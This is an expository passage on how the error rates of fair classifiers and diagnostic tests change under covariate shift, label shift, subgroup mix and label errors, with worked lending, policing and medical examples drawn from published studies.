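| Chance of default | Applicants before | Would default | Applicants after | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 300 | 30 |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | 400 | 160 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 300 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 1,000 | 430 |

Before the change, the lender refuses 100 people, 80 of whom would default. The TPR is 80/260, or 31%, and the FPR is 20/740, or 2.7%. After the change, it refuses 300 people, 240 of whom would default, so the TPR is 240/430, or 56%, and the FPR is 60/570, or 10.5%. Suppose a second group started with the same mix and kept it. The classifier satisfied equalized odds before the change, but afterwards the groups' TPRs differ by 25 percentage points and their FPRs by 8.

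In both groups, four in five refusals are still correct, so the PPV remains 80%. The lender has therefore kept predictive parity but lost equalized odds, the reverse of what happened at the hospital after its shift. Predictive parity survived partly because only one score lies above the lender's threshold. If there were several, the mix of scores among refused applicants could also change, which could change the PPV.

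Because the score stays calibrated, some change in its error rates is unavoidable when prevalence changes. But the new prevalence does not determine the new error rates, as these mixes show:

| Shares with 10%, 40% and 80% risk | Prevalence | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 26% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 68%, 16%, 16% | 26% | 49% | 4.3% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 35% | 23% | 3.1% |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 43% | 56% | 10.5% |

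The TPR can rise while prevalence stays the same, or fall while prevalence rises. The hospital's three-valued score had a TPR of 40% in group B. If prevalence there had risen from 10% to 30% only because the mix of scores changed, the new TPR could have been anywhere from 0% to 95%.

A lender that mistakes covariate shift for label shift can badly overestimate the default rate. In the example, the selection rate rises from 10% to 30%. Putting 30% and the old error rates into the formula for estimating prevalence gives (0.30 − 0.027)/(0.308 − 0.027), or 97%, when the true prevalence is 43%. Correcting the scores for this estimate would turn a 10% risk of default into 92%, and the lender would refuse everybody. The EM method's estimate is little better, at 87%. Averaging the uncorrected scores gives the correct figure of 43%.

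The formulas hold only if the score stays calibrated. This is guaranteed only if the score uses all the relevant features whose mix has changed. A score based on neighbourhood alone becomes too low when incomes fall within neighbourhoods. A recession can also make people with the same income more likely to default, for example because their jobs are less secure. Neither covariate shift nor label shift describes that change. If the odds of default doubled at every level of risk while the mix stayed at 60%, 30% and 10%, prevalence would rise to 37% and the TPR would fall from 31% to 24%.

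### An earlier dispute about ROC curves

Researchers argued over the same issue in 2005, without reference to demographic groups. ROC curves had become popular in machine learning partly because they were supposed to stay the same when an outcome became more or less common. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued against expecting this stability where the classes depend causally on some of the attributes, or where a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates.

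In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) retell Webb and Ting's example of a golfer who plays if and only if the weather is pleasant and the day is free. Suppose half of all days are pleasant and half are free, independently, so the golfer plays on 25% of days. A model that looks only at the weather predicts golf on every pleasant day. It never misses a game, but it is wrong on the pleasant days when the golfer is busy, which gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 25/75, or 33%. If 80% of days become pleasant, the golfer plays on 40% of days and the FPR rises to 67%. If instead 80% of days become free, the golfer again plays on 40% of days, but the FPR falls to 17%.

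Fawcett and Flach accepted that the error rates will probably change in cases like this, where the features cause the outcome, but replied that the outcome causes the features in other realistic applications. In infectious disease, they said, the symptoms should stay the same unless the organism mutates. Their other example is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with heated vapour. Ageing heating elements fail more often, so more tubes come out with uneven coatings, but each defective tube gives the same kind of test readings as before.

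They also conceded part of the point about subclasses. In mobile phone fraud, the outcome produces the calling patterns, but teenagers and business users call differently, so error rates can change if one group grows faster than the other. Both sides accepted that changing the class proportions by sampling at random within each class does not change the ROC curve.

Webb and Ting disagreed with Fawcett and Flach mainly about what to assume when nobody has checked. Webb and Ting wanted people to have a reason for relying on the ROC curve before they did so. Fawcett and Flach thought it was impossible to say which causal direction is more common, and asked critics to show how often the assumption fails, how much harm results and what to use instead. Webb and Ting's caution matters more for equalized odds. A lender comparing two models on one population may still choose the right one if both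 ROC curves move together, but a lender relying on equal error rates across groups can no longer do so once one group's curve moves and the other's does not.

### Unequal error rates under a common standard

In the lending example, the lender refuses everyone with at least a 50% chance of default, regardless of group, before and after the shift. Several writers argue that the gap in error rates then reflects the groups' risks and is not a sign of unfair treatment.

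The argument comes from research on police searches. Researchers often test for discrimination by comparing how often searches of each group find contraband, reasoning that police who search one group on weaker evidence will find contraband less often in that group. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police who search anyone with a chance of at least 10% will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers, although they apply the same rule to everybody. The problem, called infra-marginality, is that a difference in standards would appear in how police treat drivers near the 10% threshold, but the success rate averages over drivers far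 above it.

Comparing search and success rates can even identify the wrong group as the one treated more harshly. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In one situation, police search red drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband and blue drivers who have at least a 35% chance, so the rule is harsher on red drivers. In the other, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so the rule is harsher on blue drivers. Search and success rates alone cannot distinguish the two situations. Simoiu and colleagues developed a statistical test that estimates the thresholds, applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, and concluded that infra-marginality can mislead the usual test in practice.

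Corbett-Davies and Goel extend the argument to TPRs and FPRs, which also follow from a group's distribution of risk and the threshold. In their hypothetical example, prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve black people, and courts release the new defendants because few are likely to commit violence. The policy would arguably hurt black communities, but it would lower the FPR for black defendants by adding people whom courts release. If the first mix in the table represents 1,000 defendants with a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of reoffending, adding another 1,000 with a 10% chance lowers the FPR from 2.7% to 1.2%, though the courts treat each of the original defendants as before.

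Long gives an example without any history of injustice. An organizer has to exclude people over six feet tall from a caving trip but knows only their stride lengths. Suppose men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Because men have longer strides on average, a single cut-off might wrongly exclude 50% of the men who are short enough to go and 20% of the women who are. To equalize these rates, the organizer would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride and the same chance of being too tall. Long also imagines a scheme that pays defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require black defendants to meet a higher threshold to receive the money.

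Under a common threshold on a calibrated score, the group with the higher prevalence can have the lower FPR, contrary to Long's claim that its FPR is always higher. The direction of the gap also depends on how risk is spread within each group. Suppose a tenth of the drivers in each group in the contraband example are of the riskier type. Prevalence is then 8.4% among white drivers and 5.9% among black drivers, but police search 2.7% of innocent white drivers and 5.3% of innocent black drivers.

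Restoring equal error rates would require the lender to treat applicants with the same risk differently. To bring the second mix's TPR back down to 31%, it could refuse only a random 55% of that group's applicants who have an 80% chance of default, while refusing all such applicants in the other group. Even then, the FPRs would be 5.8% and 2.7%. The 2023 revision of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper, with three additional authors, concludes that constraints of this kind typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning some other policy would serve every relevant goal better.

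The best reply is that a group's distribution of risk depends partly on what the decision-maker chooses to measure. Suppose the lender stops checking individual incomes in the group whose mix has changed and gives all 1,000 applicants the group's average score of 0.43. The score is still calibrated. If the lender uses a threshold of 0.4 for both groups, it refuses all 1,000, including the 570 who would repay. Of those 570, 270 would have been scored at only a 10% risk if the lender had checked their incomes. The FPR is 100% in this group and 27% in the other, where the lender still checks incomes. Comparing error rates reveals this problem, which the lender would miss if it checked only that the score was calibrated and the threshold was the same for both groups. Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates gives a decision-maker a reason to collect better information about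 the group it predicts worst.

Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that worse information can also lower a group's FPR. They blurred estimates of violent reoffending for black defendants in the COMPAS data by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. The FPR for black defendants fell to the level for white defendants once the AUC had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. This is a good objection to equalizing FPRs alone. It has less force against equalized odds, because blurring also gives some people who would reoffend a score below the threshold. At the same FPR, a score barely better than chance has a much lower true positive rate than a good score.

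A gap that opens after covariate shift is not by itself evidence that the lender has become less fair. If the lender has good information on everyone, closing the gap may do more harm than good. If its information is much poorer for one group, the gap may be the clearest sign of a real problem. Either way, an auditor would have to examine the features and the threshold as well as the error rates.

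### Records that earlier decisions have filtered

Lenders usually learn whether applicants repay only if they approve the loan. A model trained on those records is then used to score all applicants, including kinds of people the lender used to reject. The source population is the approved applicants and the target population is everyone who applies, so covariate shift can occur without any change over time.

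Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study what happens when a developer equalizes error rates on such records. They treat repayment as the outcome, so a TPR is now the share of people who would repay whom the model approves. Suppose the developer has chosen a threshold t_g for each group g so that the TPRs are equal in the records. Let Δ_g(t) be group g's TPR among all applicants minus its TPR in the records, at threshold t. The gap that remains among all applicants is

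TPR_a − TPR_b = Δ_a(t_a) − Δ_b(t_b).

If both TPRs are ρ in the records, they are ρ + Δ_a(t_a) and ρ + Δ_b(t_b) among all applicants. Since ρ cancels, equal opportunity survives only if moving from the records to the full population changes both TPRs by the same amount.

The adjustment itself can create a gap. In a small example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. Half the applicants in each group have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 60% chance, so 750 people in each group would repay. In the past, the lender approved everyone in A. In B, it approved everyone with a 90% chance but only a random half of those with a 60% chance, so its records for B contain 450 + 150 = 600 people who repaid.

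The new model approves only people with a 90% chance. In the records, its TPR is 450/750, or 60%, in A and 450/600, or 75%, in B. The model seems to favour B, so the developer equalizes the TPRs by approving only a random 80% of B's best applicants. Among all applicants, the TPR is still 60% in A, but in B it is 360/750, or 48%. Δ_A is therefore zero and Δ_B is −12 points, which puts B's TPR 12 points below A's. Without the adjustment, both TPRs among all applicants would have been 60%.

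Kallus and Zhou describe the lender in such cases as giving one group less "benefit of the doubt". They prove that the adjusted model cannot favour that group if its repayers generally score higher in the records than among all applicants, while the other group's repayers score lower. A lender that tries to avoid defaults will usually have records with higher scores in both groups, so Kallus and Zhou also prove a weaker version, in which the group whose TPR falls more between the records and the full population ends up worse off over a range of thresholds.

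A simulation of 100,000 loan applicants illustrates the weaker version. Members of the disadvantaged group had fewer bank accounts and more late payments on average. The simulated lender approved each person with a probability equal to that person's chance of repaying, whatever their group. When the developer equalized TPRs on the approved loans, the threshold for the disadvantaged group was always higher than it would have been with data on all applicants. If the equalized TPR was between 58% and 95%, the disadvantaged group had a lower TPR than the other group among all applicants. The groups' different distributions of risk were enough to produce this gap without prejudice in the earlier decisions.

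The direction of the gap depends on how the earlier filter worked. In real credit card records, Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes and found that, over a range of thresholds, adjusted models would disadvantage people below the median age. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the models disadvantaged older people. If the filter had depended only on group membership, no gap would have appeared, because only the groups' sizes would have changed.

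### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou's main test with real data uses records from the New York police programme of stopping, questioning and sometimes searching people in the street. Police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. The records cover only people whom the police stopped.

Kallus and Zhou took stops for suspected possession of a weapon and trained a model to predict who was innocent. They imagined that police would use it to decide whom to target across the whole city. They made one version satisfy equal opportunity on the stop records, by equalizing the share of innocent people it would target, and another satisfy equalized odds. Then they estimated the error rates for the city's population:

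| | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalized odds | Weapon carriers missed, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group in the stop records | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| White, city | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black, city | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, city | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic, city | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Other, city | 16% | 17% | 18% |

White people had the lowest rate of wrongful targeting under both versions. The equal opportunity version would target 20% of innocent white Hispanic people and 11% of innocent white people, although these rates were equal in the records. The gaps were smaller under equalized odds, which Kallus and Zhou attribute to its greater use of random decisions, but white weapon carriers were also the most likely to escape detection.

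The city figures are estimates based on strong assumptions. Kallus and Zhou gave more weight to stops from combinations of precinct and race that were rare in the records but common in census data, up to a maximum weight of 10. They assumed that, within each race and precinct, the people stopped were the same as the whole population in every other way, including the reasons for suspicion that officers recorded. This is hard to believe, because officers stop people partly for behaviour that looks suspicious, and most residents were not behaving that way. The study is better evidence that leftover gaps can be large than of their exact size in New York.

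### Keeping error rates equal under covariate shift

A lender that expects covariate shift can estimate the new error rates before anybody defaults. If its scores equal the applicants' true chances of default, the lender can put the new applicants' scores into the TPR and FPR formulas above. Any error in the scores carries over into the estimates. With these estimates, the lender could choose new thresholds for each group, though it would have to do this again whenever the mix of applicants changed.

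Reweighting the source records does not require an accurate score. Kallus and Zhou give each person a weight equal to the chance that someone with those features belongs to the target, divided by the chance that they appear in the records. In the small loan example, the lender approved half of B's applicants who had a 60% chance of repaying, so each of the 150 who repaid counts twice. The weighted number of repayers is 450 + 300 = 750 and the TPR is 60%, which shows that B did not need an adjustment.

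This requires the lender to have kept the rejected applications, or to have other data on the target population. It also requires the earlier decisions to have depended only on recorded features. If loan officers rejected people because of something they noticed in an interview, the rejected applicants may be less likely to repay than approved ones with the same records. Kallus and Zhou mention that the assumption can also fail if the most creditworthy applicants borrow elsewhere. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of people who never appear in the records.

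In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out that reweighting is also unstable, because a few people whose features are rare in the source data but common in the target data can dominate the result. Using German credit data, they created covariate shifts of increasing size and measured the TPR gap between men and women. Two existing methods, including the thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, corrected the gap on the source data, but on the target data it tended to widen as the shift grew.

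Their own method trains a classifier against an imaginary opponent. The opponent assigns outcomes to the unlabelled target applicants to make the classifier's errors and TPR gap as large as possible, but its assignments must match certain averages in the source data, such as the average income of people who repaid. This makes the classifier's predictions more cautious for kinds of applicants that the source data barely cover. Rezaei and colleagues report better predictions and smaller fairness violations than methods that dealt only with fairness, only with covariate shift, or with both.

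A developer who knows the causal structure can instead use only features chosen so that the chance of the outcome, given those features, stays the same when the population changes. Rezaei and colleagues note that the exact structure is usually hard to establish. A lender would need to know which of an applicant's circumstances lead to default and which merely accompany it, and whether a downturn changes the circumstances, their effects, or both.

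## When the kinds of cases change or the labels are wrong

The invariance proof assumes that a group's ill patients look the same in the target as in the source. This can fail even when the disease causes every feature the model uses, because one diagnosis usually covers several kinds of patient. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, for example, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) tested people with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Pathologists examined stained tissue under a microscope, and a laboratory searched for the bacterium's DNA. The DNA test found the infection in 98% of the Portuguese and 93% of the Mozambicans. The pathologists found 96% of those infections in Portugal but only 66% in Mozambique.

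The same pathologists examined both sets of samples, so a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation. Lunet and colleagues think the Mozambicans had fewer bacteria in their stomachs. Among infections that both tests found, 5% were mild in Portugal and 21% in Mozambique. The true difference may be larger, because these figures leave out the infections the pathologists missed. If they missed only mild ones, mild infections made up 9% of the total in Portugal and 47% in Mozambique.

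The two prevalences differed by only five percentage points, but the TPRs differed by 30 points, so similar prevalence does not guarantee similar error rates.

### The TPR as an average over kinds of case

Suppose the hospital's disease has a severe form and a mild form, and the model flags 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If half of a group's ill patients have the severe form, the TPR is 77.5%. If only a fifth do, the TPR is 67%, even though the model detects each form as well as before.

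In general, let w_k be the share of a group's ill patients who have subtype k, and r_k the share of those patients whom the model flags. Then

TPR = Σ w_k r_k.

If the shares change to w′_k while the model still flags each subtype at the same rate,

change in TPR = Σ (w′_k − w_k) r_k.

The shares add up to one in both populations, so whatever some subtypes gain, others lose. The total amount that moves is d = ½ Σ |w′_k − w_k|, which statisticians call the total variation distance between the two mixes. Moving a share of patients from one subtype to another changes the TPR by that share times the difference between the two subtypes' rates. This gives a limit:

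|change in TPR| ≤ d × (highest r_k − lowest r_k).

In the example, d is 0.3 and the rates differ by 0.35, so the limit is 10.5 points, which equals the fall from 77.5% to 67%. The change always equals the limit when there are two subtypes, and is usually smaller when there are more. The same formulas apply to the FPR, with subtypes of healthy patients in place of subtypes of ill ones. For example, the model might often flag healthy people who have scars from an old infection.

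The earlier limit for new kinds of case, that a fraction e of unfamiliar patients can change the TPR by at most e, holds however often the model flags those patients. A hospital that knows its subtype rates can usually set a tighter limit. It can also ignore distinctions that don't affect the model's output. For example, if two strains of a bacterium produce the same scans, their proportions can change without affecting the TPR.

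Events that change prevalence often change the mix of severe and mild cases too, so the TPR can change even though prevalence does not appear in the formula. Suppose group B starts with 50 severe and 50 mild cases per 1,000 patients, and the number of cases rises to 300. If the hospital has begun screening people without symptoms, it might find 10 more severe cases and 190 more mild ones, and the TPR would fall to 67%. If people with mild symptoms have started staying at home during an epidemic, the extra cases might be 190 severe and 10 mild, and the TPR would rise to 88%. Prevalence in B is 30% in both scenarios, and if group A's mix has not changed, the groups' TPRs are now 10.5 percentage points apart.

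Equalized odds can fail even when the mix of cases changes in the same way in both groups. Suppose a model flags 95% of severe and 60% of mild cases in group A, and 90% of severe and 65% of mild cases in group B. In the source population, half of each group's cases are severe, and these rates happen to average to the same TPR, 77.5%. If the severe share falls to a fifth in both groups, the TPR becomes 67% in A and 70% in B.

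### A second demographic trait

Age or sex can define subtypes just as severity does. Suppose the model flags 80% of ill men and 80% of ill women in group A, but 65% of ill men and 95% of ill women in group B. If half of the ill patients in each group are women, both TPRs are 80%. Women's share of the ill patients can then rise to four fifths without the disease becoming more common in either sex, and if it does, the TPR stays at 80% in A but rises to 89% in B.

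Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, study this kind of change. They distinguish the group g from another trait t whose proportions change. They assume that

q(x, y, g | t) = p(x, y, g | t),

so people with a given value of t are the same as before in every other respect, including how many of them are ill. If t is the group itself, only the groups' sizes change and equalized odds survives. If t is another trait, the features of a group's ill patients can change, as they did in B, and group-wise label shift then fails.

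If the hospital knows the new proportions, it can calculate the new error rates by reweighting the source data, as Kallus and Zhou do. If women go from half of patients to four fifths, each woman gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each man a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If B has 50 ill women and 50 ill men, the weighted numbers are 80 and 20, and the TPR is (0.95 × 80 + 0.65 × 20)/100 = 89%.

Giguere and colleagues use these weights in Shifty, the method that had low accuracy in Taturyan and colleagues' test across American states. Shifty splits the labelled data in two and trains a candidate model on one half. It uses the other half to calculate an upper confidence limit for the model's unfairness after the shift. If this limit is within the user's tolerance, Shifty returns the model. Otherwise, it returns no solution. If the user knows only a range for each new proportion, Shifty uses the least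 favourable proportions within those ranges.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult income data, with race as the group and sex as the changing trait. In one shift, the less common sex fell from 32% of the population to 15%. They also used the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university, with sex as the group and race as the changing trait. Shifty kept the proportion of unfair models it released below their 5% limit, which competing methods often exceeded. But a model counts as unfair even if it exceeds the tolerance only slightly. One competing method, RFLearn, exceeded a five-point demographic parity limit in every trial on the Adult data, but by less than two points on average.

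Shifty often found no solution for equalized odds on the student data. Giguere and colleagues attribute this to the strict tolerance, which capped the sum of the differences in the two error rates at 0.1. The size of the shift probably contributed. One racial group grew from 0.6% of students to 30%, so each of its roughly 260 members in the data counted 50 times, and estimates that rely so heavily on a few people have wide confidence limits.

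The researchers created the shifts by resampling, so that any failure would come from the algorithm. They warn that the guarantee may not hold if the user picks the wrong trait. For example, a hospital that prepares for a change in the proportion of women is not protected against a change in age. It could instead equalize error rates across every combination of group, sex and age, because each group's overall rate would then stay the same however the mix changed. But five traits with two values each make 32 combinations, and many of them would contain too few ill patients to measure a TPR.

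### Diseases defined by a cut-off

Doctors call it the spectrum effect when a test's TPR or FPR differs between populations because the cases, or the non-cases, are of different kinds. Medical teaching often leaves this out. The tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable". According to *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025), critics have argued for decades that sensitivity and specificity depend on patients' characteristics and should not be treated as "universal constants". *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the mistake to the usual definition of sensitivity, which does not specify the population that the people with the disease belong to.

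The effect is hard to avoid when the disease is one end of a continuous scale. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses the example of diabetes, defined by a cut-off of 7.0 mmol/L in true fasting glucose. Any single measurement contains some error, so a test is most likely to misclassify people close to the cut-off. If glucose levels rise throughout a population, more people have diabetes, and on average those who have it are further above the cut-off and those who don't are closer to it. The TPR and the FPR therefore both rise.

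A rise in prevalence can affect error rates differently depending on its cause. Suppose a test flags 2% of people well below the cut-off, 30% of those just below it, 70% of those just above it and 98% of those well above it. Group B has 700, 200, 80 and 20 people per 1,000 in these four bands.

| Change in group B | Prevalence | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 76% | 8% |
| More cases and fewer non-cases, with the same mix of each | 30% | 76% | 8% |
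| Glucose rises throughout the group, to 400, 300, 200 and 100 people | 30% | 79% | 14% |
| Doctors lower the cut-off, so people just below the old one now count as ill | 30% | 45% | 2% |

The theorem covers only the second row. In the last row, nobody's health has changed, but the new definition has added 200 borderline cases that the test seldom flags. If the new criteria apply to only one group, or add more borderline cases to one group than to another, they break equalized odds even though neither the patients nor the model has changed.

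Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated rising levels with bell-shaped distributions. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points across the range of prevalence. They conclude that these measures are independent of prevalence only under conditions that are "rarely met", such as when a disease is truly either present or absent. This is slightly overstated, because removing cases at random would not change either rate, even for diabetes. But few natural causes of diabetes would add cases in the same proportions at every level above the cut-off.

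The way researchers recruit the source population can have the same effect. In another example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, researchers evaluate a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic. The test has a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3%. In a second study, which covers the general population, many people are borderline and the rates are 72% and 8%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's rates and 50% using the second's. Similarly, if a developer tunes a model to satisfy equalized odds on clear-cut cases, its error rates may differ between groups once the patients include borderline cases.

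### Prevalence and accuracy in published studies

Meta-analyses, which combine many studies of the same medical test, can show how common the spectrum effect is by showing how often a test's error rates vary between populations. In 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis. The association with prevalence was statistically significant in eight of the 23. For example, in studies of spiral CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%.

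Across the 23 meta-analyses, specificity was lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity did not vary consistently with prevalence. At the average rate of change, a 20-point rise in prevalence would correspond to an increase in the FPR from 10% to about 14%.

A larger body of evidence, published in 2023, covers 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. The researchers divided the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence and compared the odds of a correct result:

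| Quarter of studies, by prevalence | Odds of detecting a case, relative to the lowest quarter | Odds of clearing a non-case, relative to the lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest | 1.47 | 0.47 |

For a test with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in the lowest quarter, these odds ratios imply a TPR of about 85% and an FPR of about 19% in the highest. If group B's rates rose that much while group A's stayed the same, equalized odds would fail, with a gap of about five points in TPR and nine in FPR.

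But the studies differed in much more than prevalence, so the figures do not show that a rise in prevalence changes a test's error rates. Some studies took place in specialist clinics, where general practitioners had already filtered out the easy negatives, and others took place in the community. Scan readers may also have expected more disease in some places and called more doubtful scans positive. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold, which by itself raises both the TPR and the FPR, as in the figures. An upward drift along a continuous scale produces the same pattern, and so do errors in the labels.

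*Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared studies of the same tests in referred and unreferred patients. Some tests were more sensitive or more specific in primary care, others were less so, and no pattern applied to all of them. If prevalence itself were responsible, the direction of the change should have been fairly consistent. These results suggest that a hospital has to consider its own test and patients rather than apply a standard correction for prevalence.

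### Simulated studies with known biases

Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, asked which flaws in medical studies could create this association. They simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people for each of several scenarios, with true prevalence from 10% to 90%. The test under study had a TPR of 80% or 90% and an FPR of 20% or 10%, and in some scenarios these rates depended on the kind of person. The labels came from a second test, the reference standard, which was either perfect or imperfect. The imperfect versions detected 60% to 90% of cases and labelled 5% to 15% of non-cases as cases.

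They then calculated the rank correlation between each study's estimated prevalence and its estimated error rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together, and 0 means no consistent relation. In the table, the correlations for the FPR are those for specificity with the sign reversed:

| Scenario | TPR and FPR, perfect reference | TPR and FPR, imperfect reference |
|---|---|---|
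| One kind of person | −0.03 and −0.01 | 0.86 to 0.87, and 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Spectrum effect: two kinds of people, in proportions unrelated to prevalence | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.60 to 0.65, and 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Confounding: the kind that the test reads less well is also ill more often | −0.60 and 0.62 | 0.34 to 0.46, and 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Partial verification: only some people with a negative test get the reference test | 0.04 and 0.05 | 0.81 to 0.82, and 0.92 to 0.97 |
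| Dependent errors: both tests are less accurate on the same kind of person | Not applicable | 0.69 to 0.70, and 0.81 to 0.93 |

An imperfect reference standard was enough to create a strong association between prevalence and the test's measured error rates in every scenario, although the true error rates never depended on prevalence. With a perfect reference standard, only confounding created a clear association. Lu and colleagues illustrate confounding with tuberculosis in children. HIV makes children more likely to catch tuberculosis and weakens the immune response that the tuberculin skin test detects. Where HIV is common, tuberculosis is therefore more common and the skin test misses a larger share of cases.

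In the main simulations, where 50% to 90% of people with a negative result received the reference test, partial verification made the estimates wrong but did not make them correlate with prevalence. When Lu and colleagues let that proportion fall as low as 10%, the TPR and FPR correlated weakly with prevalence (0.23 and 0.26), even with a perfect reference test. A study that follows up few negative results leaves out many of the cases the test missed, which inflates its TPR, and many healthy people, which inflates its prevalence and FPR.

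Lu and colleagues conclude that the association in the literature is between estimates and not between the underlying quantities. When the cause is confounding, this holds for the TPR within each subgroup but not for the overall TPR. The skin test's TPR stays the same among children with HIV and among children without it. But its actual TPR for all children with tuberculosis is lower where HIV is common, and a hospital that audits equalized odds looks at that overall rate. If HIV spread in one group and not in another, the test would start to miss a larger share of cases in the first group.

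The zero correlations for the spectrum effect should not reassure the hospital either. The true TPR in those simulations still varied between 80% and 90% from one study to the next, but the variation was unrelated to prevalence. Such a change in TPR can disrupt equalized odds as much as one that follows prevalence.

When the data included each person's kind, Lu and colleagues analysed each kind separately and the association disappeared. The same approach helps with equalized odds. A hospital that measures error rates separately for severe and mild cases can tell whether a lower TPR in B comes from a new mix of cases or from worse performance on each kind. The model fails equalized odds either way, but retraining may do little about a change in the mix.

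The simulations show that each flaw could produce such an association, but not how much each contributed to it in the 6,909 real studies. A rank correlation also does not measure the size of an effect, though for label errors that size is easy to calculate.

### How label errors distort an audit

Suppose the hospital's model still has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups. The hospital's labels come from a reference standard that detects 90% of true cases and wrongly labels 5% of healthy people as ill. Its mistakes are independent of the model's, so among truly ill patients the model flags 80% whatever their recorded label, and among healthy patients it flags 10%. Per 1,000 patients, the audit finds:

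| | Group A, prevalence 10% | Group B, prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and recorded as ill | 90, of whom 72 flagged | 270, of whom 216 flagged |
| Healthy but recorded as ill | 45, of whom 4.5 flagged | 35, of whom 3.5 flagged |
| Measured TPR | 76.5/135 = 57% | 219.5/305 = 72% |
| Measured FPR | 93.5/865 = 11% | 90.5/695 = 13% |

The auditor would wrongly report a 15-point violation of equal opportunity. Both groups would have had a measured TPR of 57% before the disease spread in B, so the shift would also appear to have caused the violation.

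The cause is again a changing mix. The recorded cases consist of truly ill people and mislabelled healthy ones, and the model flags these two kinds at different rates. If v is the share of recorded cases who are truly ill,

measured TPR = FPR + v (TPR − FPR).

Here v is 67% in A and 89% in B. Where the disease is rare, mislabelled healthy people make up a larger share of the recorded cases, because more people are healthy and can be mislabelled.

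Labelling healthy people as ill therefore distorts the measured TPR, and missing ill people distorts the measured FPR. If the reference standard never labelled a healthy person as ill, v would be 1 and the measured TPR would be correct at any prevalence, even if the standard missed half of the cases. Likewise, in Lu and colleagues' simulations, the correlation for the TPR barely changed with the share of cases that the reference standard missed.

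Label errors can also hide a real violation. Suppose B's new cases are harder to detect and its true TPR has fallen to 63%. The measured TPR in B is then 57%, the same as in A. The measured FPRs are 12% and 11%, so the audit detects no violation, although an ill patient in B is 17 points less likely to be flagged than one in A. This gap could also exist at the original test. If prevalence had been 10% in A and 30% in B from the start, a developer could have created it by adjusting thresholds until the measured TPRs matched.

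Labels may also be less accurate in one group than in another. If researchers had relied on the microscope, they would have put the prevalence of *H. pylori* at 95% in Portugal and 64% in Mozambique, a difference of 32 points. The DNA test shows a difference of only five. A hospital with labels like these could mistake poor diagnosis in one group for lower prevalence.

The size and direction of the error depend on whether the model and the reference standard make the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues mention two tests for tuberculosis that both depend on the amount of bacteria in the sample, so they tend to miss the same children. Such agreement makes a test look better than it is. A model trained on faulty labels may learn to repeat their faults. In the hospital, suppose the model flags every healthy person whom the reference standard wrongly labels as ill, while its overall FPR is still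 10%. The measured TPR is then 117/135, or 87%, in A and 251/305, or 82%, in B. The false gap has reversed, and A now seems better served.

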